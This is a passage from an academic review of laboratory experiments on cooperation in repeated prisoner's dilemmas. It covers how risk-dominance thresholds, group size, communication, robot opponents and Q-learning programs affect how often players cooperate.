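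Cooperation varied widely even among games in which it was risk-dominant. The survey compares two games with δ = 0.875. In the first, the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector are both a third of R − P. In the second, the gain is half of R − P and the loss is three and a half times R − P. The formula for p* gives 0.05 for the first game and 0.35 for the second. By the seventh repeated game, 86% of people cooperated in the first round of the first game, compared with about a third in the second.

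Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated separate slopes for p* below and above one half. In the fifteenth repeated game, cooperation fell by about 11 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in p* below one half. Above one half, the estimated drop was only about 3 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cooperation is low throughout the upper half of the range and rises steadily as p* falls from one half toward zero. It is less certain that the slope changes at one half, because the difference between the two slopes was not significant (p = 0.10 in the fifteenth repeated game and 0.30 in the seventh).

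Dal Bó and Fréchette also could not determine whether p* predicts cooperation better than the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, because the two measures had a correlation of −0.92 in the games that experimenters happened to choose. They preferred p* on theoretical grounds.

### Changing only the sucker payoff

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), who proposed the five axioms described in the previous section, also tested their threshold in the laboratory with 200 people and ten combinations of payoffs and δ. Nine of the ten have a cooperative equilibrium, but cooperation is risk-dominant in only five. When the existence and risk-dominance thresholds implied different changes in cooperation between games, behaviour followed the risk-dominance threshold.

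A pair of games with δ = 0.75 isolates the effect of S. In both games, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is R − P, so the existence threshold is 0.5. The loss from cooperating with a defector is R − P in one game and 8(R − P) in the other, which raises p* from 0.33 to 0.80.

Breitmoser (2013) reanalysed the second half of these sessions and estimated how often people cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. With the smaller loss, they cooperated 91% of the time after mutual cooperation. He could not give a figure for the larger loss because fewer than three of the 40 players had been in that situation at least three times. The two games are equally favourable to cooperation by the existence threshold.

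### Games of known length

In a game with a known last round, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, for the reasons given in the first section. Yet people in experiments often cooperate in such games, and more so when the game is longer. A common explanation was that reasoning backwards from the end gets harder with more rounds.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, proposed a different one. A longer game also makes cooperation less risky, just as it does when the game ends at random. They measured this by adapting p* to finite games. In the formula, the fixed number of rounds H takes the place of the expected number, 1/(1−δ):

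p* = (P−S) / [H(R−P) − (T−P) + (P−S)].

At R = 40, this gives a p* of 0.72 for two rounds, 0.27 for four and 0.12 for eight. A game of exactly four rounds therefore has the same p* as a game with δ = 0.75, which lasts four rounds on average, although only the game with δ = 0.75 has a cooperative equilibrium. The calculation still compares only grim trigger and always-defect, so it leaves out cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which is a better reply to grim trigger than either.

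Embrey and colleagues first reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 people. First-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games, low and declining in four-round games, and rising with experience in games of eight or ten rounds. The adapted p* helped explain these choices even when the analysis accounted for the number of rounds. The researchers then ran a new experiment that included two games of different lengths, with payoffs chosen to make p* the same in both. First-round cooperation stayed similar in the two games throughout the experiment, whereas it should have been higher in the longer game if it depended on the difficulty of backward reasoning.

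The absence of a cooperative equilibrium affected play later in the game. With experience, people in every experiment came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, cooperating as long as the partner does until some chosen round and defecting from then on. Once they did, the first defection came earlier and earlier, as backward induction implies. This change was slow. In simulations that extended play well beyond the length of a session, cooperation kept falling but could remain substantial for a long time in the games most favourable to it. In these games, p* predicted how often people began by cooperating, and the equilibrium analysis predicted the later shift towards earlier defection.

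Another comparison suggests that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium matters separately from p*. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had people play games that ended at random and games of fixed length with the same expected number of rounds, and therefore the same p*. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) lists the cooperation rates for his two sets of payoffs as 35% and 36% when the game lasted four rounds on average, and 24% and 25% when it lasted exactly four. Based on p* alone, we would expect no gap, though some of the gap must come from people defecting as the known end approached, because these rates cover all rounds.

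### What people learn from one game to the next

The measures predict cooperation much better for experienced players than for beginners. For one typical set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated in the survey that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first repeated game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. If people worked out p* before they started, the effect should be large from the beginning.

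People's recent games influenced whether they cooperated. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though the next partner was usually someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of fifteen rounds than after one of five. Most people knew roughly how long to expect a game to last, so the length of the previous game should have made little difference to someone calculating the value of cooperation from the rules.

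Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a model in which learning of this kind does most of the work. Only the first move of each repeated game changes with experience. Player i begins repeated game s by cooperating with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−(α + β × Δ + eᵢ(s)))],

where Δ is δ minus the risk-dominance threshold and eᵢ(s) is the player's accumulated experience, which starts at zero. After each repeated game, the player adds λ times her total payoff to e if she had opened by cooperating, and subtracts λ times her total payoff if she had opened by defecting. The model rescales payoffs so that a round of mutual cooperation earns 1 and a round of mutual defection earns 0. A profitable opening move thus becomes more likely and a costly one less likely. The player holds no beliefs about partners and does not plan ahead.

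In the model, everyone follows the same fixed rule after the first round. People cooperate an estimated 99.5% of the time after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after exactly one player defected and 1.2% after mutual defection. This rule is a version of Breitmoser's Semi-Grim strategy. These three rates, together with α, β and λ, are the model's six parameters.

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the estimated parameters (α = −0.268, β = 1.291, λ = 0.182) give a 48% chance of cooperating at the start of the first repeated game. After a four-round first game, the chance of cooperating at the start of the second depends on how the first went.

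| Experience in the first repeated game | Total payoff | Chance of opening the next with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated throughout | 4 | 66% |
| Player cooperated once, partner always defected | −0.87 | 44% |
| Player defected throughout, partner cooperated once | 1.67 | 40% |
| Both defected throughout | 0 | 48% |

An opening that leads to mutual cooperation makes cooperating much more likely, and no other opening makes it more likely. At R = 32 the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises to 3.57, nearly as much as the 4 from four rounds of mutual cooperation, while a lone cooperator loses 1.86. Experience in that game favours defection unless most partners cooperate.

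### Forecasting sessions in advance

Nay and Vorobeychik had already shown that a statistical model could predict behaviour in games it had not been fitted to. They compiled 168,386 choices from 30 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Using the rules of the game and, after the first round, both players' previous moves, they predicted individual moves with 86% accuracy. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder instead tried to predict a session's average cooperation rate without using any choices from that session.

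They simulated a large population that followed the learning rule and played the same number of repeated games, of the same lengths, as the people in the session. To test the forecasts, they divided the 161 sessions into ten groups and predicted each group using the six parameters estimated from the other nine. They also ran two harder tests. In one, they predicted games from a range of Δ that they had left out of the estimation. In the other, they estimated the model from the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others.

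The table shows the typical size of the errors, in percentage points (the square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper).

| Predictor | New sessions | New range of games | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Regression on Δ alone | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

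The machine-learning methods could use δ, the payoffs, Δ, the number of repeated games and how far the games' actual lengths differed from their expected lengths. The best of these methods varied by test. For new sessions it was Lasso, a form of regression that discards weak predictors, and its errors were statistically indistinguishable from the learning model's. The learning model had a clearer advantage when it had to extrapolate, although for new games its lead over the best alternative was not quite statistically significant. Changing the model so that people also learn in later rounds did not improve its forecasts, and including two types of learner improved them only slightly.

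A regression on Δ alone removes most of the error from predicting the same average everywhere. In the learning model, this may be because Δ affects which opening move earns more, and people learn from their payoffs. For each session, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared the average total payoff of people who opened by cooperating with that of people who opened by defecting. When Δ was negative, those who opened by defecting earned more on average in all but one session. When Δ was between 0 and 0.15, the two groups earned about the same on average, and first-round cooperation showed no clear trend. Above 0.15, first-round cooperation rose over the session. The researchers calculate that learning accounts for about 88% of the differences between games in predicted first-round cooperation at the end of a session, and the direct effect of Δ for 12%.

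On this account, risk dominance predicts cooperation because it indicates which opening move will prove profitable, and people need not calculate it or even understand it. The same should go for p*, which is closely related to Δ. (The forecasts were slightly worse when Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used p* instead.)

Reinforcement also makes outcomes less predictable when neither opening has a clear advantage. In simulations of 14-person groups over 10,000 repeated games, 90% of the groups at R = 48 and δ = 0.5 ended with average cooperation between 0% and 79%. At R = 32 and δ = 0.5, the range was 0% to 4%. All the simulated people had the same learning rule, so the differences came entirely from chance in their early choices, their partners and the lengths of their games. An experiment with only two or three sessions of an intermediate game could easily misrepresent how much people cooperate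 in it.

### Which strategies people use

p* assumes that cooperative players use grim trigger, so it matters whether they do. A strategy is hard to observe directly. If two people cooperate in every round, their choices are equally consistent with grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, because neither ever has to respond to a defection.

Dal Bó and Fréchette dealt with this in 2011 by developing a method they later called the strategy frequency estimation method. The researcher lists candidate strategies, and the method assumes that each person uses one of them in every repeated game but sometimes makes a mistake. It then finds the share of each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that make the observed sequences of choices most likely. Because the method uses many repeated games per person, a few games in which a person's partner defected can reveal how that person would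 have responded to defection in the others.

The method, applied to the later part of the 2011 sessions with six candidate strategies, estimated the share of always-defect at 92% when R = 32 and δ = 0.5, and at 0% when R = 48 and δ = 0.75. In the second game, tit-for-tat had the largest share, 56%. Always-defect and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of all the data. In the survey, always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat made up the majority in 15 of 17 treatments. Win-stay, lose-shift never had a sizeable share, even though it can be an equilibrium strategy and tit-for-tat usually cannot.

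The estimated share of each cooperative strategy depends heavily on which candidate strategies the estimation includes. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the original list gave 30% for unconditional cooperation and 27% for grim trigger. When other researchers re-estimated the same data with eleven candidates, these shares fell to 0% and 4%. The share for always-defect was 11% both times. The estimates therefore seem fairly reliable for separating people who always defect from people who are willing to cooperate, but not for determining which cooperative strategies people use.

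Dal Bó and Fréchette also asked people to specify their strategies in advance. At R = 48 and δ = 0.75, 35% chose grim trigger, 30% tit-for-tat and 12% always-defect. The split between grim trigger and tit-for-tat doesn't affect p*.

Breitmoser disputes the idea that people follow fixed rules. He analysed about 37,000 choices by 748 people in four experiments and found that they cooperated roughly 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 30% after only one player defected and 10% after mutual defection. When only one player had defected, it made almost no difference which one. A tit-for-tat player would respond in opposite ways to those two cases, so Breitmoser concludes that people randomise, as in his Semi-Grim strategy.

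As evidence for fixed strategies, the survey reports that five simple ones exactly match 84% of play in repeated games of at least two rounds, once people have played four. But many of these games are short and give a player few chances to depart from a simple rule, so the figure is less decisive than it sounds. Randomisation seems the better assumption, at least for forecasting, because learning models in which people choose among fixed strategies had significantly larger errors in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's tests.

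### Several explanations for the same pattern

Experimenters set the payoffs and δ, so there is good reason to believe that changing them changes how much people cooperate. It is much harder to say why, because changing p* in these experiments always meant changing what people stood to gain or lose. A correlation between p* and cooperation therefore doesn't show that people defect because they doubt their partners.

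At least four explanations fit the main pattern. People may form beliefs about their partners and choose the better reply, as in the derivation of p*. They may repeat opening moves that earned them more, without forming beliefs. They may be playing Breitmoser's randomised equilibrium, which becomes possible at the same threshold. Or they may like to cooperate, some more than others. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* shows that a theory with this varying taste for cooperation can also account for how behaviour changes with the game.

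The effect of a previous partner's choice does not show whether people learn by updating beliefs or by reinforcement, because both imply more cooperation after a partner cooperates. Someone who meets a cooperator may become more optimistic about the next partner, but she has also just played a game in which cooperating was more likely to be rewarded. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes what people expect of their partners while keeping the payoffs and δ fixed.

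## Experiments that change players' doubt about each other

If p* predicts cooperation because players doubt each other, then changing that doubt should change how much they cooperate, even when the payoffs and δ stay the same. To test this, researchers have changed the number of players, let players talk before the game, or replaced the human partner with a program.

### Adding players

Boczoń and colleagues extended the prisoner's dilemma to N players. Everyone gets $20 in a round if all cooperate and $11 if all defect. Cooperating costs a player X dollars in the current round, whatever the others do. A player who defects while all the others cooperate gets $20 + X, and one who cooperates while anyone else defects gets $11 − X. After each round, players learn whether all the others cooperated, but not how many defected. There is a 75% chance of another round.

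Suppose again that each player chooses between grim trigger and always-defect. Choosing grim trigger costs X in the first round. It brings an extra $9 in every later round, but only if all the other players chose it too. A player can expect three more rounds, so success is worth $27. If Q is the probability that all N − 1 others play grim trigger, trying to cooperate pays when

Q × 27 ≥ X.

For other payoffs and discount factors, (R−P) × δ/(1−δ) takes the place of 27.

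Q is a belief about the whole group. To turn it into a belief p about each of the other players, we need to know how a player thinks their choices are related. If her beliefs are fully correlated, she expects the others either all to play grim trigger or all to defect. Then Q equals p, and

p* = X/27

for a group of any size. If her beliefs are independent, Q equals p multiplied by itself N − 1 times, so

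p* = (X/27)^(1/(N−1)).

For two players, both formulas give the ordinary p*, which is 0.33 at X = $9. With four players and the same cost, a player still needs a one-in-three chance that all the others will cooperate. If the others choose independently, each must be 69% likely to cooperate, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33. The existence threshold is 0.5 at X = $9 and 0.1 at X = $1. It does not change with group size, because it assumes that a player is certain that everyone else will cooperate.

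Boczoń and colleagues chose their treatments so that changes in cost and group size would cancel out in the independent p*. It stays at 0.33 when the group grows from two players to four and X falls from $9 to $1, and at 0.69 when the group grows from four to ten with the same cut in X. In the experiment, 252 University of Pittsburgh students each played 20 repeated games with changing partners. The table shows behaviour in the last five games.

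| Players | X | p*, correlated | p*, independent | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, later rounds | All others cooperated, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 36% | 19% | 0% |

Adding players greatly reduced cooperation at both costs, whereas it would have made no difference if beliefs were fully correlated. Boczoń and colleagues also estimated how much correlation would best fit the data, on a scale from 0 for independent beliefs to 1 for fully correlated ones. Their estimates were 0.09 for the first round and 0.03 for later rounds.

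The cancelling comparisons gave more mixed results. In later rounds, two players cooperated at a similar rate when cooperating cost $9 (45%) as four players did when it cost $1 (41%), as the independent version of p* predicts. Four players at $9 and ten at $1 should also have matched, but their rates were 0.6% and 19%. In the first round neither pair matched, with cooperation higher at $1 by 29 and 32 percentage points.

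So p* for larger groups predicts cooperation in later rounds better than in first rounds. One likely reason is that an attempt to cooperate that risks little is worth making even when it will probably fail. If four players each start by cooperating 79% of the time, all four do so in only 39% of games, and the other attempts fail immediately. In two-player games, first-round and later-round cooperation usually rise and fall together, so it was impossible to tell from the earlier data which one p* predicts better.

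The match in later rounds is also less close than it looks. In the four-player games at $1, all the other players cooperated in 29% of later rounds, compared with 45% in the two-player games. In the ten-player games, nobody saw all nine others cooperate during the last five games, so the 19% who cooperated in later rounds gained nothing by doing so.

The prediction was furthest off in the four-player game at $9. The pooled two-player data imply that about 16% of people would cooperate in later rounds of a game with a p* of 0.69. Boczoń and colleagues suggest that repeated failure drove cooperation below that level. All four players in a group cooperated in only one of 1,145 rounds.

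In another four-player treatment at $9, two cooperators were enough for the group to succeed. This makes success easier but adds a doubt about who will cooperate. A player's cooperation makes a difference only if exactly one other player cooperates. If none does, the attempt fails, and if two or three do, the group succeeds anyway. At this cost, no belief about the others makes grim trigger the better choice, so p* is 1. Groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, compared with 36.0% in the original two-player game, even though any two of the four players could have produced success. But they did much better than groups that needed all four to cooperate, where p* is only 0.69. Thus p* ranked the treatments correctly in the first comparison and wrongly in the second.

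Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions, without warning and with X fixed at $9. When people moved from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% in the next game. When they moved from pairs to groups of four, cooperation fell gradually, reaching 17% by the last game. Reinforcement alone does not easily explain the jump, since cooperating had rarely paid in the previous ten games. People may have realised that one partner is easier to rely on than three, although the fresh start may account for some of the increase.

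### From two players to nine

Adding players often also raises the existence threshold, which makes it hard to tell why larger groups cooperate less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, 2025) avoided this by keeping T, R, P and S the same in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Unlike in the Pittsburgh experiment, each player's payoff depended on the share of the others who were cooperating, so a single defector did less damage in a large group. Participants could change their move at any moment, and games lasted a minute on average.

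Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of four or more rarely reached full cooperation. The existence threshold was the same for every group size, so it cannot explain the decline.

The independent formula for p* correctly predicts this order. In the baseline version of the game, with δ measured over tenths of a second (the researchers' time unit), it gives 0.002 for two players, 0.12 for four and 0.45 for nine. These values are all below one half, so grim trigger is risk-dominant at all three group sizes. But groups of nine rarely cooperated, so the cutoff at one half did not predict their behavior.

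Part of the problem may be the assumption that players can respond to a defection within a tenth of a second. If they need a full second, p* rises to 0.26 for four players and 0.60 for nine, and cooperation in the largest groups is no longer risk-dominant. But with a p* of 0.26, we would still expect four players to cooperate more than they did.

In some sessions, participants used a slider to choose any level of cooperation between none and full, and they cooperated much less than people who had only two options. This result also fits poorly with an explanation based on risk, because participants with the slider could have limited their losses by starting with a small amount and building up from there.

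Varying group size is also an imperfect way to change players' doubt about each other. In a larger group, an attempt to cooperate fails more often, so people who repeat what has worked would learn to defect without forming any belief about the others. It is also harder to tell who defected.

### Letting players talk

Communication changes what players expect of each other without changing the payoffs, δ or the number of players. Boczoń and colleagues tested it in the four-player game at $9, where cooperation had almost disappeared. Participants played ten games without communication, then exchanged free-form messages before each of the next ten. In the last five games, 98.8% cooperated in the first round and 80.6% in later rounds, compared with 0.6% in later rounds without communication.

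Talking helped people reach a cooperative equilibrium that left some room for doubt about the other players, but it had far less effect when cooperation was barely an equilibrium. The researchers repeated the treatment with δ = 0.5, where a player can expect only one more round. Success is then worth $9, exactly what the attempt costs, so cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is certain that all three others will cooperate. With chat, 30.0% of people started by cooperating, but only 4.4% cooperated in later rounds.

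In their 2021 draft, Boczoń and colleagues described strategic uncertainty as the causal channel. They are more careful in the published version, where they point out that messages may convince players that the others understand the game, or may make strangers feel closer and easier to trust. Players may also be reluctant to break a promise once they have made it. All of these could raise cooperation, but only some of them work by changing what a player expects.

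Measuring beliefs helps narrow this down. Andres had 132 students at the University of Potsdam play five repeated games, each with a new partner, at T = 100, R = 90, P = 80 and δ = 0.75. Some could chat with their partner for a minute before each game. The sucker payoff S was either 70 or 0, which reproduces the pair of games in the previous section that differ in p* but not in the existence threshold. In the first and last games, participants stated how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate.

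| Treatment | p* | Average belief, first game | Average belief, last game | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, S = 70 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 53% | 53% |
| No chat, S = 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 36% | 19% |
| Chat, S = 70 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 90% | 100% |
| Chat, S = 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 87% | 70% |

The cooperation rates are for the first round. Chat raised both beliefs and cooperation in the first game, before anyone could have learned from past payoffs which opening move works. Reinforcement alone cannot explain that early difference.

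The table also fits the idea that people compare their belief with p*. With chat and S = 70, the average belief was far above p*, and almost everyone cooperated. With no chat and S = 0, the average belief was far below p*, and few people cooperated. With chat and S = 0, the average belief began slightly above p* and ended below it, while cooperation fell from 87% to 70%.

Participants stated their beliefs just after choosing their own move, so some may have adjusted the belief to justify the choice. Andres also did not pay them for accurate beliefs, and each treatment had only 30 or 42 people. These are reasons for caution, but the beliefs did move in the direction the explanation requires.

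Boczoń and colleagues concluded that p* becomes redundant once players can explicitly coordinate, since cooperation was nearly universal in a game where p* implies very little cooperation. But Andres found that S, the payoff from being exploited, still mattered with chat. People with S = 70 cooperated significantly more than those with S = 0 in the last game, although there was no significant difference in the first. If messages had removed all doubt, S should not have mattered.

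The content of the messages also supports this. Andres used a machine-learning method to sort the conversations into two groups. In one, players mostly just agreed to cooperate. In the other, they also mentioned risk, trust and the option to defect, and in later games these players had lower beliefs that the other player would cooperate and cooperated less themselves. The simplest way to reconcile the results is to assume that chat changes players' beliefs and that p* is still the level those beliefs have to reach. If so, predicting cooperation requires knowing both.

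Changing the order of moves can also change players' doubt about each other. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, point out that letting one player move first does not change the conditions under which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. But the second player sees the first player's move before responding, so does not risk cooperating with someone who defects in that round. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, experiments confirmed the predicted effects of strategic uncertainty in these games.

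### A robot that everyone knows is playing grim trigger

A more direct approach is to tell people exactly what their opponent will do. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2022) paired people with a program and told them it played grim trigger. The screen showed the program's next move before the participant chose. Because the opponent was a program, there was also no other person to help or exploit.

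The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15. Against a known grim-trigger player, cooperating earns more than defecting when δ is above the existence threshold, which is 0.5 for these payoffs. At δ = 0.7, the expected total is 250 points for cooperating throughout and 190 for defecting from the start. At δ = 0.1, it is 83 for cooperating and 123 for defecting. Each participant played 24 games with six values of δ, and the best policy was to cooperate throughout the eight games with δ above 0.5 and defect throughout the other sixteen.

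| Participants | First-round cooperation, δ = 0.1 | First-round cooperation, δ = 0.7 | Made all 48 choices optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 university students | 10% | 76% | 2% |
| 149 online workers | 26% | 74% | 1% |

Duffy and colleagues calculated from pooled data on games between people that raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 would increase cooperation from 16% to 63% among players with 25 games of experience. Cooperation rose more when students played against the robot, as we would expect if doubt about the partner normally weakens the response to δ.

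But removing doubt did not produce optimal play. About a quarter of people still defected in the first round at δ = 0.7. More than half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could only lose them points because the robot would never cooperate again. Many also started by cooperating and defected later, and did so more as they gained experience. Duffy and colleagues think these people were trying to guess the last round, although the chance of the game ending was the same after every round.

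Requiring 48 perfect choices is a strict test, and students chose optimally about 65% of the time. In a later version of the paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) added a third group of students who played longer games, with four in a row at the same δ. Only 3% of them played perfectly, and 40% cooperated at least once after defecting, so the errors were not limited to short games or inexperienced online workers.

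Some people who fail to cooperate with human partners in a game that favours cooperation might have defected even if they had known that their partner was playing grim trigger. Researchers often attribute such failures to doubt about the partner, but doubt may not explain all of them.

We can't tell from this design whether risk dominance loses its predictive power once doubt is gone. The risk-dominance threshold for these payoffs is 0.57. Predictions based on the two thresholds differ only when δ is between 0.5 and 0.57, and none of the six values of δ fell in that range.

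### Programs that imitate people or maximise payoffs

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) told people what kind of opponent they faced, but not its strategy. They recruited 1,847 people online and assigned each to one of three kinds of opponent. Some played other people. Some played an imitator, a program that copied the choices of a randomly selected human participant in similar situations. The rest played an optimiser, a program trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible against the imitators.

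The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0. These put the existence threshold at 0.375 and the risk-dominance threshold at 0.583. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium at all three values of δ in the experiment, but risk-dominant only at 0.85. The table shows how often the human participants cooperated in the first round, excluding their first three games.

| Opponent | δ = 0.4 (p* = 0.92) | δ = 0.55 (p* = 0.56) | δ = 0.85 (p* = 0.14) |
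|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Imitator | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Optimiser | 10% | 8% | 57% |

If the risk-dominance threshold predicted behaviour perfectly, cooperation would be the same at 0.4 and 0.55 and 100 percentage points higher at 0.85. With human opponents, cooperation rose by 12 points from 0.4 to 0.55, and the gap between the average rate at these two values and the rate at 0.85 was 29 points. With the imitator, the rise from 0.4 to 0.55 was no longer significant, and the gap was 37 points. With the optimiser, the gap was 48 points. Blonski and colleagues conclude that the threshold predicts human behaviour better when people play a payoff-maximising program.

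Most of that improvement comes from the two lower values of δ, where the optimiser never opened with cooperation and people learned to defect against it. At δ = 0.85, the optimiser always opened with cooperation, yet people cooperated with it less than with each other. They earned an average of 87 points against it, compared with 70 against other people, while the optimiser earned 56. This suggests many people were exploiting it. The jump in cooperation at the threshold became larger even though cooperation above the threshold fell.

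The comparison with the imitator is more revealing, because it behaved like a human participant and yet people cooperated with it 11 to 23 percentage points less. Either they expected it to cooperate less than people do, despite the description they had read, or they cared less about its earnings, which went to nobody. Only the first would be an effect of doubt, so changing the opponent does not isolate doubt either, even when the opponent's behaviour stays the same.

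### Social preferences, mistakes and doubt

Social preferences seem to matter. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player is at least 92% sure that their partner plays grim trigger, yet 41% of people cooperated with human partners. Boczoń and colleagues also found more unconditional cooperators when cooperating cost $1 than when it cost $9, which could help explain why p* did poorly in the first round.

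A general liking for cooperation does not explain the other results so easily. Someone who cooperates out of kindness has no obvious reason to stop when she moves from a pair to a group of four, where cooperating costs her the same and benefits more people. She might stop if she enjoys cooperating only when the others cooperate too, but then her choice depends on what she expects them to do.

*A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, by Melis Kartal and Wieland Müller, combines the two ideas by treating individual differences as the source of doubt. In their theory, cooperation is risky because players do not know how much their partners like to cooperate. Kartal and Müller designed the theory partly to account for the effects of communication and the order of moves, neither of which changes the standard conditions for a cooperative equilibrium. The reasoning behind p* instead starts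 from doubt about the other player's strategy and does not explain where that doubt comes from.

Limited reasoning is the hardest rival to dismiss, because the robot experiment shows it at work where there is nothing to doubt. Duffy and colleagues explain their results with a model of inattention. A person starts with a default estimate of how much better cooperation is than defection, based on life outside the laboratory, and then tries to work out the true difference for the game at hand. Her final estimate is

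λ × (what she works out) + (1 − λ) × (her default),

where λ is closer to 1 for people who reason more precisely. She cooperates if the result is above zero. The model implies that less precise reasoners will respond less to δ and rely more on their defaults.

People with higher scores on a test of cognitive reflection earned more and made fewer pointless attempts to cooperate after defecting. People who described themselves as patient cooperated more, as though they were applying a general habit, but only among those with lower scores. Those with higher scores also tended to be the ones trying to guess the last round, so they were not simply more rational.

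Limited reasoning can explain why behaviour changes gradually with p* instead of switching at one half. It less easily explains why cooperation rises from almost nothing to 80% when people can talk, unless the messages also teach players how the game works. Neither chat experiment tested whether people kept cooperating once they could no longer talk.

The evidence suggests that doubt is one reason people defect. The best support comes from the chat experiments, particularly Andres's, in which stated beliefs and cooperation rose together while payoffs stayed the same. The evidence does not support the stronger claims that p* captures only doubt or that people would play optimally without doubt.

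### Agents that hold no beliefs

A basic Q-learning program has no belief about its partner that an experiment could change. It can't respond to a message unless its designer includes messages in its state. If p* matters for such a program, it must be through the payoffs the program receives.

The optimiser in the experiment by Blonski and colleagues shows how this can happen. It learned from payoffs against a fixed population of imitators, and it behaved as if it had compared the share of cooperators with the risk-dominance threshold, p*, even though it was never given that threshold. If we treat everyone who opened with cooperation as a grim-trigger player, about 53% of the human population cooperated at δ = 0.55, just short of the 56% needed for cooperation to be the better choice, and the optimiser learned to defect. At δ = 0.85, 77% cooperated when only 14% were needed, and the optimiser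 learned to cooperate.

For an agent like this, the share of cooperative partners it meets replaces the belief. Risk dominance assumes even odds, which need not match that share. The assumption worked here partly because the population happened to cooperate about half the time at δ = 0.55. Against a population with few cooperators, the same program could learn to defect even well above the risk-dominance threshold.

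Adding players should also discourage learning agents from cooperating, because attempts to cooperate will fail more often, whether or not anyone expects them to. But when every agent is learning, the share of cooperators changes as they learn, and p* alone does not determine where it will end up.

Studies of programs that learn together give conflicting results. Boczoń and colleagues report that, in a companion study, learning algorithms reproduced the main results of both the two-player experiments and their own larger games. But the Q-learning programs that Kasberger and colleagues trained almost never cooperated in a game where most students did.

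## Q-learning programs playing the games given to people

The game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 is one of twelve that Kasberger and colleagues gave to Q-learning programs. They combined rewards of 32, 40 and 48 with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, and kept the other payoffs at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. Earlier laboratory experiments covered eight of these games. For the other four, they recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, who each played up to 15 repeated games with changing partners. All twelve games therefore have cooperation rates for both people and programs.

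### Training the programs

For each game, Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of programs. The two programs in a pair played only each other, in a single repeated game that lasted throughout training. At first they chose almost every move at random, then explored less and less. In the baseline setting, the exploration rate fell to one half after about 1,300 rounds and to 1% after about 8,800. In a high-exploration setting, the same decline took fifty times as long. The programs had a learning rate of 0.15 and remembered one round.

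Training ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The pair then played 1,000 more rounds with learning and exploration switched off, and the programs' cooperation rates come from these rounds. The rates for people cover whole sessions, including their first attempts, which lowers them relative to the programs' rates. In the four new games, people cooperated in 68% to 73% of rounds in their first repeated game and 86% to 99% in their last.

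The table lists the games in order of p*, from the riskiest for cooperation to the safest.

| Game | p* | People | Programs, baseline | Programs, high exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.35% | 0% |
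| R = 32, δ = 0.9 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.9 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.9 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

People cooperated more than the baseline programs in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. More exploration made the programs more cooperative in the three safest games, but less cooperative or no more cooperative in the others. With high exploration, the programs cooperated more than people at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48, by a small but statistically significant margin.

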